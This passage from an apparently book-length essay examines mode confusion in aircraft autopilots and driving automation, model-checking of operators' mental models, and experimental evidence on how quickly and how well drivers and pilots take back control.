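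The formal model is a state machine, a set of states with rules for which events lead from one to another. A Level 2 car, for example, might have three states: off, speed control only, and speed control with steering. If the camera loses the lane markings, the car stops steering but keeps controlling its speed, and a small symbol turns grey. The driver's mental model may have only two states, off and on.

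A simple model can be good enough, and people operate lifts and washing machines with very crude ones. Whether the driver's two-state model is adequate depends on the task. It works for deciding whether to use the pedals, since the car controls its speed in both of the states that the driver thinks of as "on". But it is dangerous for deciding whether to hold the wheel, because the car steers in only one of them.

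Degani and Heymann's test of adequacy can be written roughly like this. Sort the machine's states into the classes that the operator has to tell apart to do the task. Let class(*s*) be the class of machine state *s*, and let belief(*u*) be the class that the operator believes the machine is in when their mental model is in state *u*. Start the machine and the mental model together and give them the same events. The mental model is adequate if

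class(*s*) = belief(*u*)

for every pair (*s*, *u*) that any sequence of events can produce.

An operator's model can fail this test in several ways. The operator may think the machine is in a safe state when it is in a forbidden one, as when a driver keeps their hands off the wheel after the car has stopped steering. The operator may expect a change that does not happen, as the Korean crew perhaps did. Or the machine may make a change that is missing from the operator's model, as when a car stops steering because the lane markings have faded. These failures overlap because an operator who is wrong about what will change is usually then wrong about the machine's state.

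The operator relies on the display because they cannot see the machine's state directly. The display can leave out details, but not when two states that look the same to the operator respond differently to the same action. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues found such a case in the system that trims the aircraft's nose up or down. Normally, if the autopilot trims the nose down and the pilot pulls back on the control column, a switch under the cockpit floor stops the trim motor. But Boeing added software called MCAS to make the aircraft handle like the previous 737, and MCAS had to be able to trim the nose down while the pilot was pulling back. The design therefore disables the switch whenever MCAS is active.

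Pulling back on the column stops the nose-down trim if the autopilot is causing it, but not if MCAS is. A pilot who does not know which one is active cannot predict the result, so the system seems random even though its behaviour is fully determined and its designers could predict it. More practice with the column would not help, because the pilot needs information from the display or from training. The crew in the first of the two 737 MAX crashes did not know that MCAS existed.

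For a machine with a handful of states, an engineer can look for disagreements by hand. For larger ones, Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, proposes using a model checker, a type of program that engineers already used to find faults in computer hardware and communication protocols. It works through the following steps:

1. Start with the machine and the mental model in their initial states.
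2. Apply every event that could happen next, such as a button press or the aircraft nearing its altitude, and record each new pair of states.
3. Check whether machine and mental model agree in each new pair.
4. Repeat from the new pairs until one of them shows a disagreement or no new pairs remain.

When the program finds a disagreement, it prints the sequence of events that led to it. A designer can then change the machine, the display or the training.

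The usual alternative is to put test pilots in a simulator. They resemble airline pilots far more closely than a two-state model does, but they only have time to fly a small fraction of the possible sequences. The model checker uses a crude model of the pilot but checks every sequence the model allows. Rushby argues from experience with hardware that an exhaustive search of a simplified model generally finds more problems than a partial search of the real system, though he wants the method to supplement simulator trials, not replace them.

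### A climb through 5,000 feet

Rushby demonstrated the method on an incident that Everett Palmer of NASA had described in 1995. The incident occurred during a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators.

The MD-88 autopilot's pitch mode governs how the aircraft climbs. In VERT SPD (vertical speed) it climbs at the rate set on a dial. In IAS (indicated air speed) it climbs at whatever rate holds a chosen airspeed. In ALT HLD (altitude hold) it stays at its present altitude. The pilot can also arm altitude capture to stop the climb at a selected altitude. If capture is not armed, an aircraft in VERT SPD or IAS keeps climbing.

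The autopilot has one more pitch mode, ALT CAP (altitude capture), which it enters by itself when capture is armed and the aircraft gets close to the selected altitude. In this mode, it flies a smooth curve to level off. Entering ALT CAP also disarms capture, which makes sense to an engineer because ALT CAP has taken over the job. But if the pilot selects another pitch mode during the curve, ALT CAP ends and nothing remains to stop the climb at the selected altitude.

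The crew in Palmer's case had broken off an approach and levelled at 2,100 feet when they were cleared to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet on the control panel, which armed altitude capture, and started a climb at about 2,000 feet a minute. As the aircraft accelerated, he called for the flaps and slats to be retracted.

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Will the aircraft stop at 5,000 ft? | Plausible belief of the pilot |
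|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain selects 5,000 ft and starts the climb | VERT SPD | Yes | Yes | It will stop |
| Captain presses the IAS button at 4,000 ft | IAS | Yes | Yes | It will stop |
| Three seconds later, the autopilot starts to level off | ALT CAP | No | Yes | It will stop |
| A tenth of a second later, the captain turns the vertical speed wheel | VERT SPD | No | **No** | It will stop |

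The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet a minute. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said. He pressed the altitude hold button and switched off the autothrottle, and the aircraft levelled at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning repeated "altitude". On a real flight, the overshoot might have put it in airspace a controller had assigned to another aircraft.

The captain's explanation was wrong. Capture had armed when he selected the altitude, and it was still armed when he pressed the IAS button. His remark makes sense if he believed that capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude, because flying past that altitude would then mean capture had never armed. He had corrected the climb without finding out what caused it, and could have made the same mistake on the next flight.

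It would be unfair to blame this on inattention. According to a slide headed *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, the pilot wanted a less abrupt level-off, so he looked at the altimeter, the climb rate and the mode display, and then reached for the wheel. The mode changed as he reached, and a tenth of a second is less than most people need to react to anything they see. Afterwards, the only sign that capture was no longer armed was a blank space where the display had shown "ALT". With less than 1,000 feet to go at 4,000 feet a minute, he had under 15 seconds to notice it.

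Rushby reduced the autopilot to two variables: the pitch mode, which has four values, and whether capture is armed, giving eight possible states. The pilot's model has only two states, capture on and capture off, and goes from on to off only when the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels. A pilot with this model might well know about ALT CAP but see it as just the way the autopilot performs a capture.

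The aircraft will stop at its altitude if capture is armed or the pitch mode is ALT CAP, so the condition for agreement is

pilot's capture is on = (capture is armed **or** pitch mode is ALT CAP).

The search found a violation in 0.24 seconds on a late-1990s desktop computer. The violation required only three events: the pilot arms capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot selects VERT SPD. These events match Palmer's incident except for the IAS step, which is not needed to produce the violation.

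Palmer had already reported the problem that Rushby found, so the more interesting results came when Rushby tried to fix it. Nancy Leveson and Palmer had analysed the case by hand and suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude and enters ALT HLD. With that change, turning the wheel during the level-off would alter the climb rate but leave the limit in place.

Rushby added the change to his model, and the search found a new mismatch between the autopilot and the pilot's model. If the pilot selects ALT HLD partway up, the autopilot disarms capture, but in the pilot's model it is still armed. A crew that paused at 3,000 feet for traffic and then resumed the climb could still go through 5,000 feet. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might have side effects, but they had not reported this one.

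Rushby then let ALT HLD leave capture armed, and the search found yet another disagreement. If the pilot pressed the capture button a second time during the level-off, capture would be cancelled both in the pilot's mental model and on the autopilot, but the aircraft would still level off. Rushby next made the autopilot ignore the button during ALT CAP, and this time the search covered all seven pairs of states that remained possible without finding a disagreement. Since the obvious repair left two further problems in a system this small, it is not surprising that designers overlook some in a system with 289 rules.

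### Possible confusions and actual ones

Rushby says he does not know whether his model matches the real MD-88 autopilot. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu make a related point in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*: engineers using formal verification can prove only that an "appropriately scaled model" has some property. Whether the aircraft also has it depends on how good the model is.

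The search also ignores how likely each sequence of events is. It has no information about how often pilots adjust the climb rate during a level-off, so it cannot rank the three MD-88 problems by how much trouble they would cause. Rushby's model also permits some physically impossible sequences, such as reaching an altitude before getting near it. A design with no disagreement in this looser model has none in a stricter one, but some of the disagreements the search finds may be impossible in flight. The simulator study was needed to show that the design would actually confuse an airline captain, and measuring how often mode confusion occurs requires observing people as they fly and drive.

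The result also depends on guessing the operator's model correctly, because "no error found" applies only to a pilot who thinks the way the analyst assumed. Another pilot may have learned on a different aircraft or forgotten a rarely used rule. Rushby's defence is that he is looking for faults, not trying to prove their absence. If a reasonable reading of the training manual can lead to error, a designer should want to know, even if few pilots read it that way. I think this defence works for the disagreements that a search finds, but it offers no assurance about those the search misses.

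The method does not cover an operator who has too much to attend to or cannot recall the right model under pressure. Rushby did add a forgetful pilot, whose belief about capture could flip at random. A light that was on whenever capture was armed solved the problem, provided that the pilot read it before each action. But his model treats reading the light and acting on it as a single step. A real pilot needs time between the two, and Palmer's captain looked at the display and was caught out by a change that came just afterwards.

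Timing of this kind is easier to study in a simulation. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the two methods to find automation surprises early in the design process, when the benefit should be greatest. The MD-88 and 737 MAX analyses were both done after the event, as Barshi and colleagues acknowledge about theirs. Neither shows how many problems the method would have caught, or how many harmless ones it would have flagged, while engineers could still change the design cheaply.

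### Systems with no short list of modes

This kind of modelling assumes that someone can write down the machine's rules. In some cars, a neural network trained on examples of driving now does much of the driving by turning camera images into a path and a speed. Engineers did not write a rule for when such a system slows down near a parked van, and it may not follow one.

Rushby replaced altitude, which has a great many possible values, with two events, "near" and "arrived", because the autopilot's own rules refer to those events. A learned driving policy is harder to simplify, mainly because nobody knows in advance which features of the scene affect its decisions, so it is unclear what the simplified model should contain. The number of possible inputs is a lesser obstacle. A one-megapixel greyscale image has 256 to the power of 1,000,000 possible values, too many for any program to search,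 but a suitable simplification could avoid that search, as it did for altitude.

A defender of human supervision can reply that operators never needed to know how a system works internally. Pilots do not know the autopilot's equations, and driving instructors do not know what a pupil is thinking, but both can supervise with a rough model of what usually happens. On this view, a driver needs only an abstraction that is adequate to the task, as in Degani and Heymann's test. If the car reliably stops for red lights, it makes no difference to the driver whether a rule or a neural network makes it stop.

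An abstraction can be very accurate and still be useless for supervision. Suppose "the car brakes for stopped vehicles" is true 9,999 times in 10,000. The driver is there for the remaining case, and the description doesn't indicate when that will be. An instructor can teach the MD-88's exception in a minute because it can be stated briefly and exactly (don't touch the vertical speed wheel during the level-off), but the exceptions of a learned policy may be impossible to state that way.

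Adding exceptions could make the driver's mental model more accurate. A driver can manage ten conditions, such as low sun, wet road and faded markings, if each one alone is a reason to take over. If the need to take over depends on the combination of conditions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases to learn. Rushby, writing before learned driving systems existed, proposed that a system may be too complex for people to operate reliably if the simplest adequate mental model of it needs many states. A learned policy could fail that test even if it drives better than most people.

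Software updates add to the difficulty. Rushby suggests checking a pilot's model of one aircraft, such as the Airbus A320, against another aircraft, such as the A340, to find what conversion training should cover. A manufacturer that retrains a network can run the old and new versions on the same recorded scenes and see where they differ. The result is a collection of scenes that someone still has to turn into advice a driver can remember.

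A car that drives with a neural network usually still has a few ordinary modes, such as off, on and requesting takeover. Engineers can model these modes and search them for traps, as Rushby did. Whether such a simple model is adequate depends on what the operator has to do. At Level 3 the driver's task is to respond to a takeover request, so a model with those three states could be adequate even if the driver has no idea what prompts the request. That holds only if engineers ensure that the car requests takeover whenever the driver is needed, and early enough for the driver to respond.

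At Level 2 the driver has to catch errors that the car has not detected. A three-state model is far too simple for this, because the car can be "on" and driving well or "on" and about to hit something. The driver must predict how the car will behave within the mode, and that behaviour comes from the network. Level 2 therefore requires the most understanding from the driver, yet it is on sale to almost everybody.

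A driver can make up for some of this by watching the road and reacting to what the car does instead of predicting it. That works when an error develops slowly enough to see and the automation does not hide it. Bainbridge feared that automation would hide such errors. Woods and Sarter note that a human colleague who was struggling would say so. A learned system that gave an early and accurate sign of difficulty would reduce the need for prediction, but Woods and Sarter also warn that simple alarms tend to come too early or too late.

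I think defenders of supervision are right in principle that an operator needs only an adequate abstraction of the system. But someone has to produce that abstraction for each system and show that ordinary drivers can use it. A researcher could test this by showing drivers scenes the car has not yet handled, asking whether it will cope, and comparing their answers with what it does. If drivers who have studied the manual do no better than guess on the scenes where the car fails, they cannot supervise it by anticipating its failures, and their safety depends on how quickly they can react.

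## What experiments show about taking back control

Researchers have measured drivers' takeover times mainly in simulators and mainly for Level 3 automation, where the driver may look away from the road until the car signals them to take over.

### A typical takeover study

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly standard experiment at Delft University of Technology. It put 57 drivers in a simulator with three large screens and a seat that did not move. The simulated car drove itself along a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h while the driver did a memory task. A blue box kept changing position on a display, and the driver had to press a button whenever it returned to where it had been a set number of steps earlier.

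Between 30 and 60 seconds into each run, the car beeped three times and displayed a request to take over. A crash blocked the lane about 194 metres, or seven seconds, ahead. The driver had to switch to manual, change lanes, pass the crash and then hand control back. Each driver did this nine times, with three densities of traffic and three versions of the memory task.

The researchers fixed the time budget at seven seconds. Eye-tracking glasses recorded when drivers first looked at the road. The simulator recorded when they pressed the button for manual control, when they first steered or braked on purpose, and how hard. It also recorded the minimum time to collision, which is how close the car came to hitting the obstacle, in seconds. After each run, the drivers rated how risky the takeover felt and how satisfied they were with it.

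The researchers analysed 466 of the 513 takeovers. They excluded 16 of the others because the driver had taken control before the request or had forgotten to press the button. A driver who starts steering but forgets the button has made a mode error, so the exclusions probably removed a few cases of mode confusion from the results.

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on takeovers and found 38 indicators of how well a takeover went, with no agreed standard. A good score on one indicator can hide a bad score on another. For example, a driver who brakes very hard will keep a long time to collision with what is ahead, but may be hit from behind.

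### Hands on the wheel, attention and stable control

The international standard for these studies ends takeover time at the start of manual driving, but researchers disagree about when that is. Some end it when the driver's hands are back on the wheel. Liang and colleagues end it at the first conscious input, which experimenters usually define as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%.

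Getting hold of the wheel is largely a reflex. The review cites studies in which the time drivers took to do it hardly changed from one traffic situation to another, although deciding what to do next was presumably harder in some situations than in others. A car that checks only for hands on the wheel may therefore return control to a driver who does not yet know why they need to take over.

The Delft experiment supports this distinction. Liang and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict drivers' responses from their age, experience and driving style, then checked how much the predictions improved when they added two other kinds of information. The first was situation awareness, measured by questionnaire and by where drivers had been looking. The second was spare capacity (how capable the driver felt minus how demanding the task seemed), together with some measures of gaze.

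Including the driver's awareness in the model reduced the error in predicting the button press by 9%, and the error in predicting the first look at the road by 10%. Including spare mental capacity made no significant difference to either. For the first conscious steering or braking, spare capacity reduced the error by 12% and awareness by only 6%, and awareness did not significantly improve the prediction once the model included spare capacity. It seems that an alert driver returns to the controls sooner, but using them sensibly depends more on spare mental capacity.

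However, drivers gave these ratings after each takeover, so poor performance could have influenced them. Someone who had just reacted slowly might have concluded that they had been drowsy or that the task was hard. *Highly automated driving* is less open to this objection because it assessed drivers' abilities separately. Working memory was the best predictor of a successful takeover, ahead of hand-eye coordination and driving experience. Surprisingly, drivers who were better at holding back an automatic response had a higher risk of collision, perhaps because they hesitated.

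Steady control takes much longer to return. In *Transition to Manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) kept measuring after the simulated car had handed over control. The handover came at fixed intervals in one condition and, in the other, when the driver had looked away from the road for too long. Steering and gaze were steadier when drivers could predict the handover, but in both conditions they needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in the lane. At 130 km/h, that is well over a kilometre of slightly unsteady driving, which would do no harm on an empty road but could matter in a narrow lane through roadworks.

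### How long drivers take

The largest collection of takeover times is still *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies. According to Liang and colleagues, it covers 520 takeover times, which range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and average 2.72 seconds. Each of the 520 is an average for a group of drivers, and Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individuals could have taken much longer. They also warn that the analysis did not cover how well people drove after taking over.

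Zhang and colleagues found that people took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device or doing a visual task, and when the request to take over made a sound or vibrated. They were also quicker if they had already taken over once in the same experiment. Age had no consistent effect. Takeover times varied more in groups with longer average times, so conditions that slow people down on average tend to slow some of them a great deal.

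Urgency affects takeover times so strongly that experiments with an imminent crash are of little use for estimating how long people take when nothing is wrong. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied these unhurried handovers in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*. According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 26 people aged 20 to 52 drove a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h), with and without a secondary task, and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. They were slower with a secondary task, and their times varied more.

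Nobody in this study was about to hit anything, so a slow response could simply mean that someone was finishing a paragraph. The results therefore don't show that a driver might need 26 seconds to avoid a crash. *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, in The Engineer, reports that the researchers also warned against using data from emergencies to set the lead time for ordinary handovers. Drivers who have been told to hurry may cope within a few seconds, but they should not have to do so every time a motorway ends.

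### Five and ten seconds at 130 km/h

A five-second budget may not be generous, even with an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds. A car travelling at 130 km/h covers about 36.1 metres a second. If it requests a takeover five seconds before it would reach an obstacle, the obstacle is about 181 metres away. At ten seconds, the distance is about 361 metres.

Experimenters usually count the budget up to the obstacle itself, but the last chance to avoid a crash comes earlier. A car that brakes hard on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, needs

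*v*² ÷ 2*a* = 36.1² ÷ 16 ≈ 81 metres

to stop. It covers that distance in about 2.3 seconds at its original speed. So a driver who means to stop has to be braking fully within 2.7 seconds of a five-second request, or within 7.7 seconds of a ten-second one.

The share of drivers who miss these deadlines depends on the spread of takeover times as well as the average. Most people respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer, so the distribution has a long tail on the slow side. A lognormal curve has this shape, and anyone can fit one to a published mean *m* and standard deviation *s*:

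σ² = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²), μ = ln *m* − σ²/2

share later than *t* seconds = 1 − Φ((ln *t* − μ)/σ)

Here Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value. In a 2018 experiment by Li and colleagues, tabulated in the Delft review, older drivers who had been reading took a mean of 4.33 seconds to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.84. These figures give σ ≈ 0.41 and μ ≈ 1.38, which put 29% of responses later than five seconds. The table shows the same calculation for three other groups. The readers are from Li's experiment, and the other two groups are from a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues.

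| Drivers | Mean (standard deviation) | 5 s: reach the obstacle before responding | 5 s: respond too late to stop | 10 s: reach the obstacle before responding | 10 s: respond too late to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, no other task, light traffic | 2.58 s (0.97) | 2% | 36% | under 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Young, on the phone, dense traffic | 3.66 s (1.24) | 13% | 76% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Young, reading | 3.61 s (1.79) | 18% | 64% | 0.8% | 3% |
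| Older, reading | 4.33 s (1.84) | 29% | 82% | 1.2% | 5% |

The five-second columns are too pessimistic, because drivers take over faster when they have less time. In a 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues, average takeover time was 2.07 seconds with a three-second time budget, 2.98 with seven seconds and 3.47 with eleven. The readers in the table faced no imminent collision, so they had little reason to rush. Some drivers could also steer round the obstacle when it was too late to stop, if the next lane was free. However, the calculation assumes that drivers brake fully from the first touch, and a driver who is still working out what is happening may press gently at first.

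The ten-second columns could be too optimistic, because they depend on the far end of the curve, where a small experiment provides hardly any data. According to the formula, older readers would take 25.7 seconds or more in about two responses per million, yet Eriksson and Stanton saw one such response in a study of 26 people. Their drivers were doing something different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a smooth curve can badly underestimate how often very slow responses occur. Even if the 5% figure is right, one older reader in twenty would respond too late to stop.

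### The margin after takeover

Since responding is only the start, Liang and colleagues propose treating the time budget as a sum:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer.

The buffer is the time left after the driver's first conscious input for braking, checking mirrors or changing lanes. Across the tabulated studies, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds, and the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. The buffer was therefore more than twice as long as the takeover time, which most researchers have concentrated on.

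The six-second figure is less reliable than it looks because it depends on which time budgets the experimenters tested. Nine of the tabulated studies compared several budgets, and in six of those the recommended budget was the longest one tested. A finding that seven seconds is better than four gives no reason to think that nine would be worse.

In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) tried to measure the best buffer directly, using what appears to be the same 57-driver experiment. They found that buffers of about five to six seconds were associated with the safest and most comfortable takeovers. But the time budget was always seven seconds, so drivers had a buffer that long only if they took over within one or two seconds. The result may show that drivers who take over quickly in easy situations do well, which would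 be true whatever the ideal buffer is. An experiment could settle the matter by varying the time budget while keeping the driver's task the same.

The comparison between conditions is more convincing. When drivers had a fixed seven seconds to take over, denser traffic made them brake harder, steer more sharply, come closer to a collision and feel they had less time. Harder memory tasks also brought them closer to a collision, but did not significantly change how much time they said they wanted. Drivers apparently recognized that traffic made taking over harder, but did not notice that they needed extra time because of the memory task they had been doing before the request.

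That is an argument for having the car work out how much time to give. It would have to predict each driver's takeover time before making the request, which is difficult. In the Delft experiment, the best model was wrong by 0.88 seconds on average, even though it used some information from after the request, such as how soon the driver first looked in the mirrors, which a real car would not have in time. The car would also need to detect a problem early enough to have a choice about when to ask.

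A much longer time budget would avoid the need for a good prediction, but Liang and colleagues discuss its possible drawbacks. They expect outcomes to improve as the budget grows and then gradually worsen, because a driver who sees no reason for the request may take it for a false alarm. This is a hypothesis, and they have not measured it. Much of the decline they expect is in comfort and traffic flow, and they assume that safety stays high for longer. Preferences also differ. In one study they cite, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. There is only weak evidence that too long a budget would be harmful for someone who may be asleep or slow to respond.

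Some cars give drivers far less time to take over than any of these experiments did. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real vehicles in situations their lane-keeping systems could not handle. One issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Hardly anybody can respond that fast, so such a request can help only a driver who is already watching and has begun to correct the steering.

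### Feeling ready and being ready

An experiment at Macquarie University in Sydney suggests that drivers may not know when they are unready to take back control. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes how participants travelled about six kilometres in a simulator, in automated and in manual driving. Those under automation rated their situation awareness higher than those who were driving, but they covered more distance before reacting to hazards. This was true of both predictable hazards, such as a car with its indicator on, and unpredictable ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

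The experimenters attribute this to drivers being out of the loop. Part of the delay might have a simpler explanation, since a person who is already steering and has a foot near the pedals can act faster than one who is not. That would not explain why drivers rated their awareness higher, though. Perhaps automation gives people more time to look around, and they mistake that comfort for awareness. Downes does not give the size of the delay, so the result is better evidence that a delay exists than of how long it is. The higher ratings are also a reason to be careful with any study, including the one at Delft, that measures awareness partly by asking people how aware they were.

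Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, tested how closely drivers' trust follows the automation's performance, using a failure that drivers could easily miss. In the experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a simulated car followed another vehicle at about 60 km/h and kept a safe distance. After two to four minutes it started to follow too closely, so that it got dangerously near when the vehicle in front slowed. Each participant completed four runs, with and without a warning to brake in both light and heavy traffic. In the runs without a warning, drivers had to notice the failure themselves.

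Trust fell sharply over the session. Before it, 74% of the 50 people in the analysis agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle, and afterwards 28% did. The share who thought automation safer than driving themselves fell from 58% to 24%. Within the session, average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.66 after runs with a warning and 3.90 after runs without one, though the car had made the same mistake in both. (Two of the three questions behind this score asked whether people understood the system and agreed with its decisions, so it does not measure trust alone.)

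Drivers therefore trust the car less after a bad enough experience. But these drivers saw four failures in about an hour and a half, whereas an owner might drive for years before seeing one. Their confidence that they could take back control changed very little. Overconfidence in that ability is more dangerous than too much trust in the car, because a driver can think a car quite unreliable and still look away from the road, expecting to deal with any problem when it comes.

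Despite its title, the paper by Correa-Jullian and colleagues reports no results on collisions or takeover times, which they leave for future work, so it cannot show whether the drivers who trusted the car more took over later. The participants were also between 19 and 39 years old, and the researchers had to discard the sessions of 22 of the original 72 volunteers.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

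Ben Morrison, who worked on the Macquarie study, told Downes that a pilot may have several minutes to detect a fault, find its cause and take over, while a driver has seconds. When a pilot has several minutes, a slow start matters less than whether they can still fly and think without the automation.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew routine and abnormal scenarios with different amounts of automation, and the researchers graded them and asked what they were thinking about. The pilots' skills in scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand were mostly intact, even though many said they rarely practised.

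The thinking skills needed to fly by hand had declined more. Pilots had trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds had wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

This experiment supports Bainbridge's prediction of a loss of knowledge much more than her prediction of a loss of manual skill. Manual skill, once learned well, may last a long time, as it does in cycling. The link with mind-wandering also suggests that supervising with full attention may keep thinking skills in use, but the experiment cannot establish this because pilots who found the mental tasks easy may have had better habits to begin with. All of these pilots had learned to fly before their years of supervising an autopilot, so the results don't show how well a skill lasts in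 someone who never learned it thoroughly.

The pilots in that experiment knew that the researchers were testing them on flying with less automation. Surprise makes it considerably harder to respond well. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that pilots regularly rehearse: a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the emergencies came in the form familiar from training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely between pilots when the same events came unexpectedly.

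In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) had 20 airline pilots recover from a stall in a moving simulator, once when they expected it and once when they did not. The pilots had more difficulty following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them, because they first had to recognise which procedure the situation called for. Lack of skill is unlikely to be the main reason, since the same pilots could carry out the procedure when they expected the stall.

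This weakens the reassurance that airline training seems to offer. A pilot who passes a simulator check has shown that they can handle a failure they were probably expecting, but not how likely they are to recover an aircraft hours into a quiet night flight. This is not a reason to dismiss the training, because untrained people would presumably do worse in both conditions, although neither experiment compared trained and untrained people.

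### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

Endsley's automation conundrum, that people become less able to take over as automation improves, is too general a claim for a single takeover experiment to test. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work or did later stages of it. A display that highlights the car in front automates an early stage, one that predicts a collision automates a later one, and a car that decides to change lanes and does so automates later stages still.

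More automation generally improved routine performance. When the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it tended to do worse and had less situation awareness. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The harm was most likely where automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. For example, a driver whose car brakes automatically may have stopped thinking about when to brake, whereas a collision warning leaves that decision to the driver.

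In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning tested professional operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator. They did not find the trade-off that the meta-analysis predicts. They argued that it may be limited to simple laboratory tasks and that designers of complex workplaces should not rely on it.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same year that the experiment was not a proper test. In their view, it used an unsuitable kind of automation, did not measure routine performance, assessed situation awareness badly and might have had too few participants to detect an effect. They added that the operators' own ratings gave some support to the lumberjack effect.

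The reply gives strong reasons to doubt that the nuclear experiment refutes the effect. An experiment that does not measure both sides of a trade-off cannot show that there is no trade-off, and a small study that finds no effect is compatible with a moderate one. But the reply does not establish that the effect is large in complex work, where the meta-analysis had little evidence. Professional crews have colleagues, alarms and procedures to help them recover, which people in a laboratory usually lack.

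Airline crews are much like the nuclear operators, while a driver alone in a car is more like the laboratory participants, so it is reasonable to expect a larger lumberjack effect in cars than in cockpits. Testing this inference would require running the same experiment on airline crews and drivers, with failures of comparable difficulty.

### What a simulator cannot reproduce

People in a simulator know they can't be hurt. Fear might make a real driver react faster, brake too hard, or freeze, and researchers can't tell from an experiment without danger which would be most common. In a simulator with a fixed seat, drivers also can't feel the car begin to slide or slow down.

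Liang and colleagues compare the 2.72-second simulator average with an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers. They treat the gap as a warning about applying simulator results to the road. But the real cars were prototypes driven by testers whose job was to watch for trouble. Because the drivers differed as well as the setting, the comparison does not show that ordinary drivers would be quicker in a real car.

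A more serious gap is that the experiments don't reproduce habituation. In the Delft experiment the request came within a minute of the automation starting, and in Eriksson and Stanton's requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, so participants could hardly forget that they would have to take over. The owner of an automated car may commute for months without a request, and by then may have changed seat position, picked up a laptop or stopped believing that a request will ever come. Zhang and colleagues found that people respond faster after one takeover, which suggests that experiments with nine takeovers underestimate how long the first will take on the road.

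A rare event also stops being rare once an experimenter stages it. Each participant can be truly surprised only once, which makes it expensive to show that takeovers are reliable. Suppose that 57 drivers each face one unexpected failure and every one of them avoids a crash. If the true chance of crashing were 5%, a result this good would still occur with probability

0.95⁵⁷ ≈ 0.05,

so the experiment could not confidently rule out one crash in every twenty failures. To rule out one in a hundred with the same confidence would take about 300 drivers without a single crash. Few takeover experiments are anywhere near that size, and many save money by testing the same people again after the surprise has worn off.

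## What pilots and drivers do in ordinary use

People in a takeover experiment know that something will go wrong, so researchers have to study operators at work and on the road to learn how they behave when they expect nothing to happen. Researchers read the reports that pilots file after a mistake, ride along on scheduled flights, send out questionnaires and put cameras in cars. These methods mostly miss operators who never realized they were confused, which is a significant limitation.

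### How the FAA's working group combined its evidence

In 1996 an FAA team reported that airline crews had trouble managing automation and staying aware of what it was doing. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) updated that work for the FAA. The working group's members, who included Woods and Sarter, came from the FAA, airlines, the pilots' union, manufacturers and universities. The group considered only the systems that manage an aircraft's path and speed, such as the autopilot, autothrottle and flight management system, and drew on several sources with different weaknesses.

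| Source | Amount | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident reports, worldwide | 26 | Investigators reconstruct the flight from several kinds of evidence | Often nobody can establish what the crew intended |
| Major incident reports, worldwide | 20 | Similar depth, including cases where pilots prevented an accident | Very few cases |
| Confidential reports from American pilots and controllers | 734, from 2001 to 2007 | The person involved explains what they were thinking | People write from memory and choose what to report |
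| Flights with a trained observer on board, worldwide | 9,155 | Ordinary flights, including those that go well | Crews know that someone is watching |
| Interviews | 11 airlines, 6 manufacturers, 1 training organisation | Experience that never reaches a database | Opinion |

Small teams read each accident and incident report and filled in a form listing possible errors, threats and design problems. Each team had to agree on its answers. The teams coded only what the original investigators had written, so they recorded no mode error if the investigating board never asked about modes. The group also found that boards around the world vary widely in the topics they cover.

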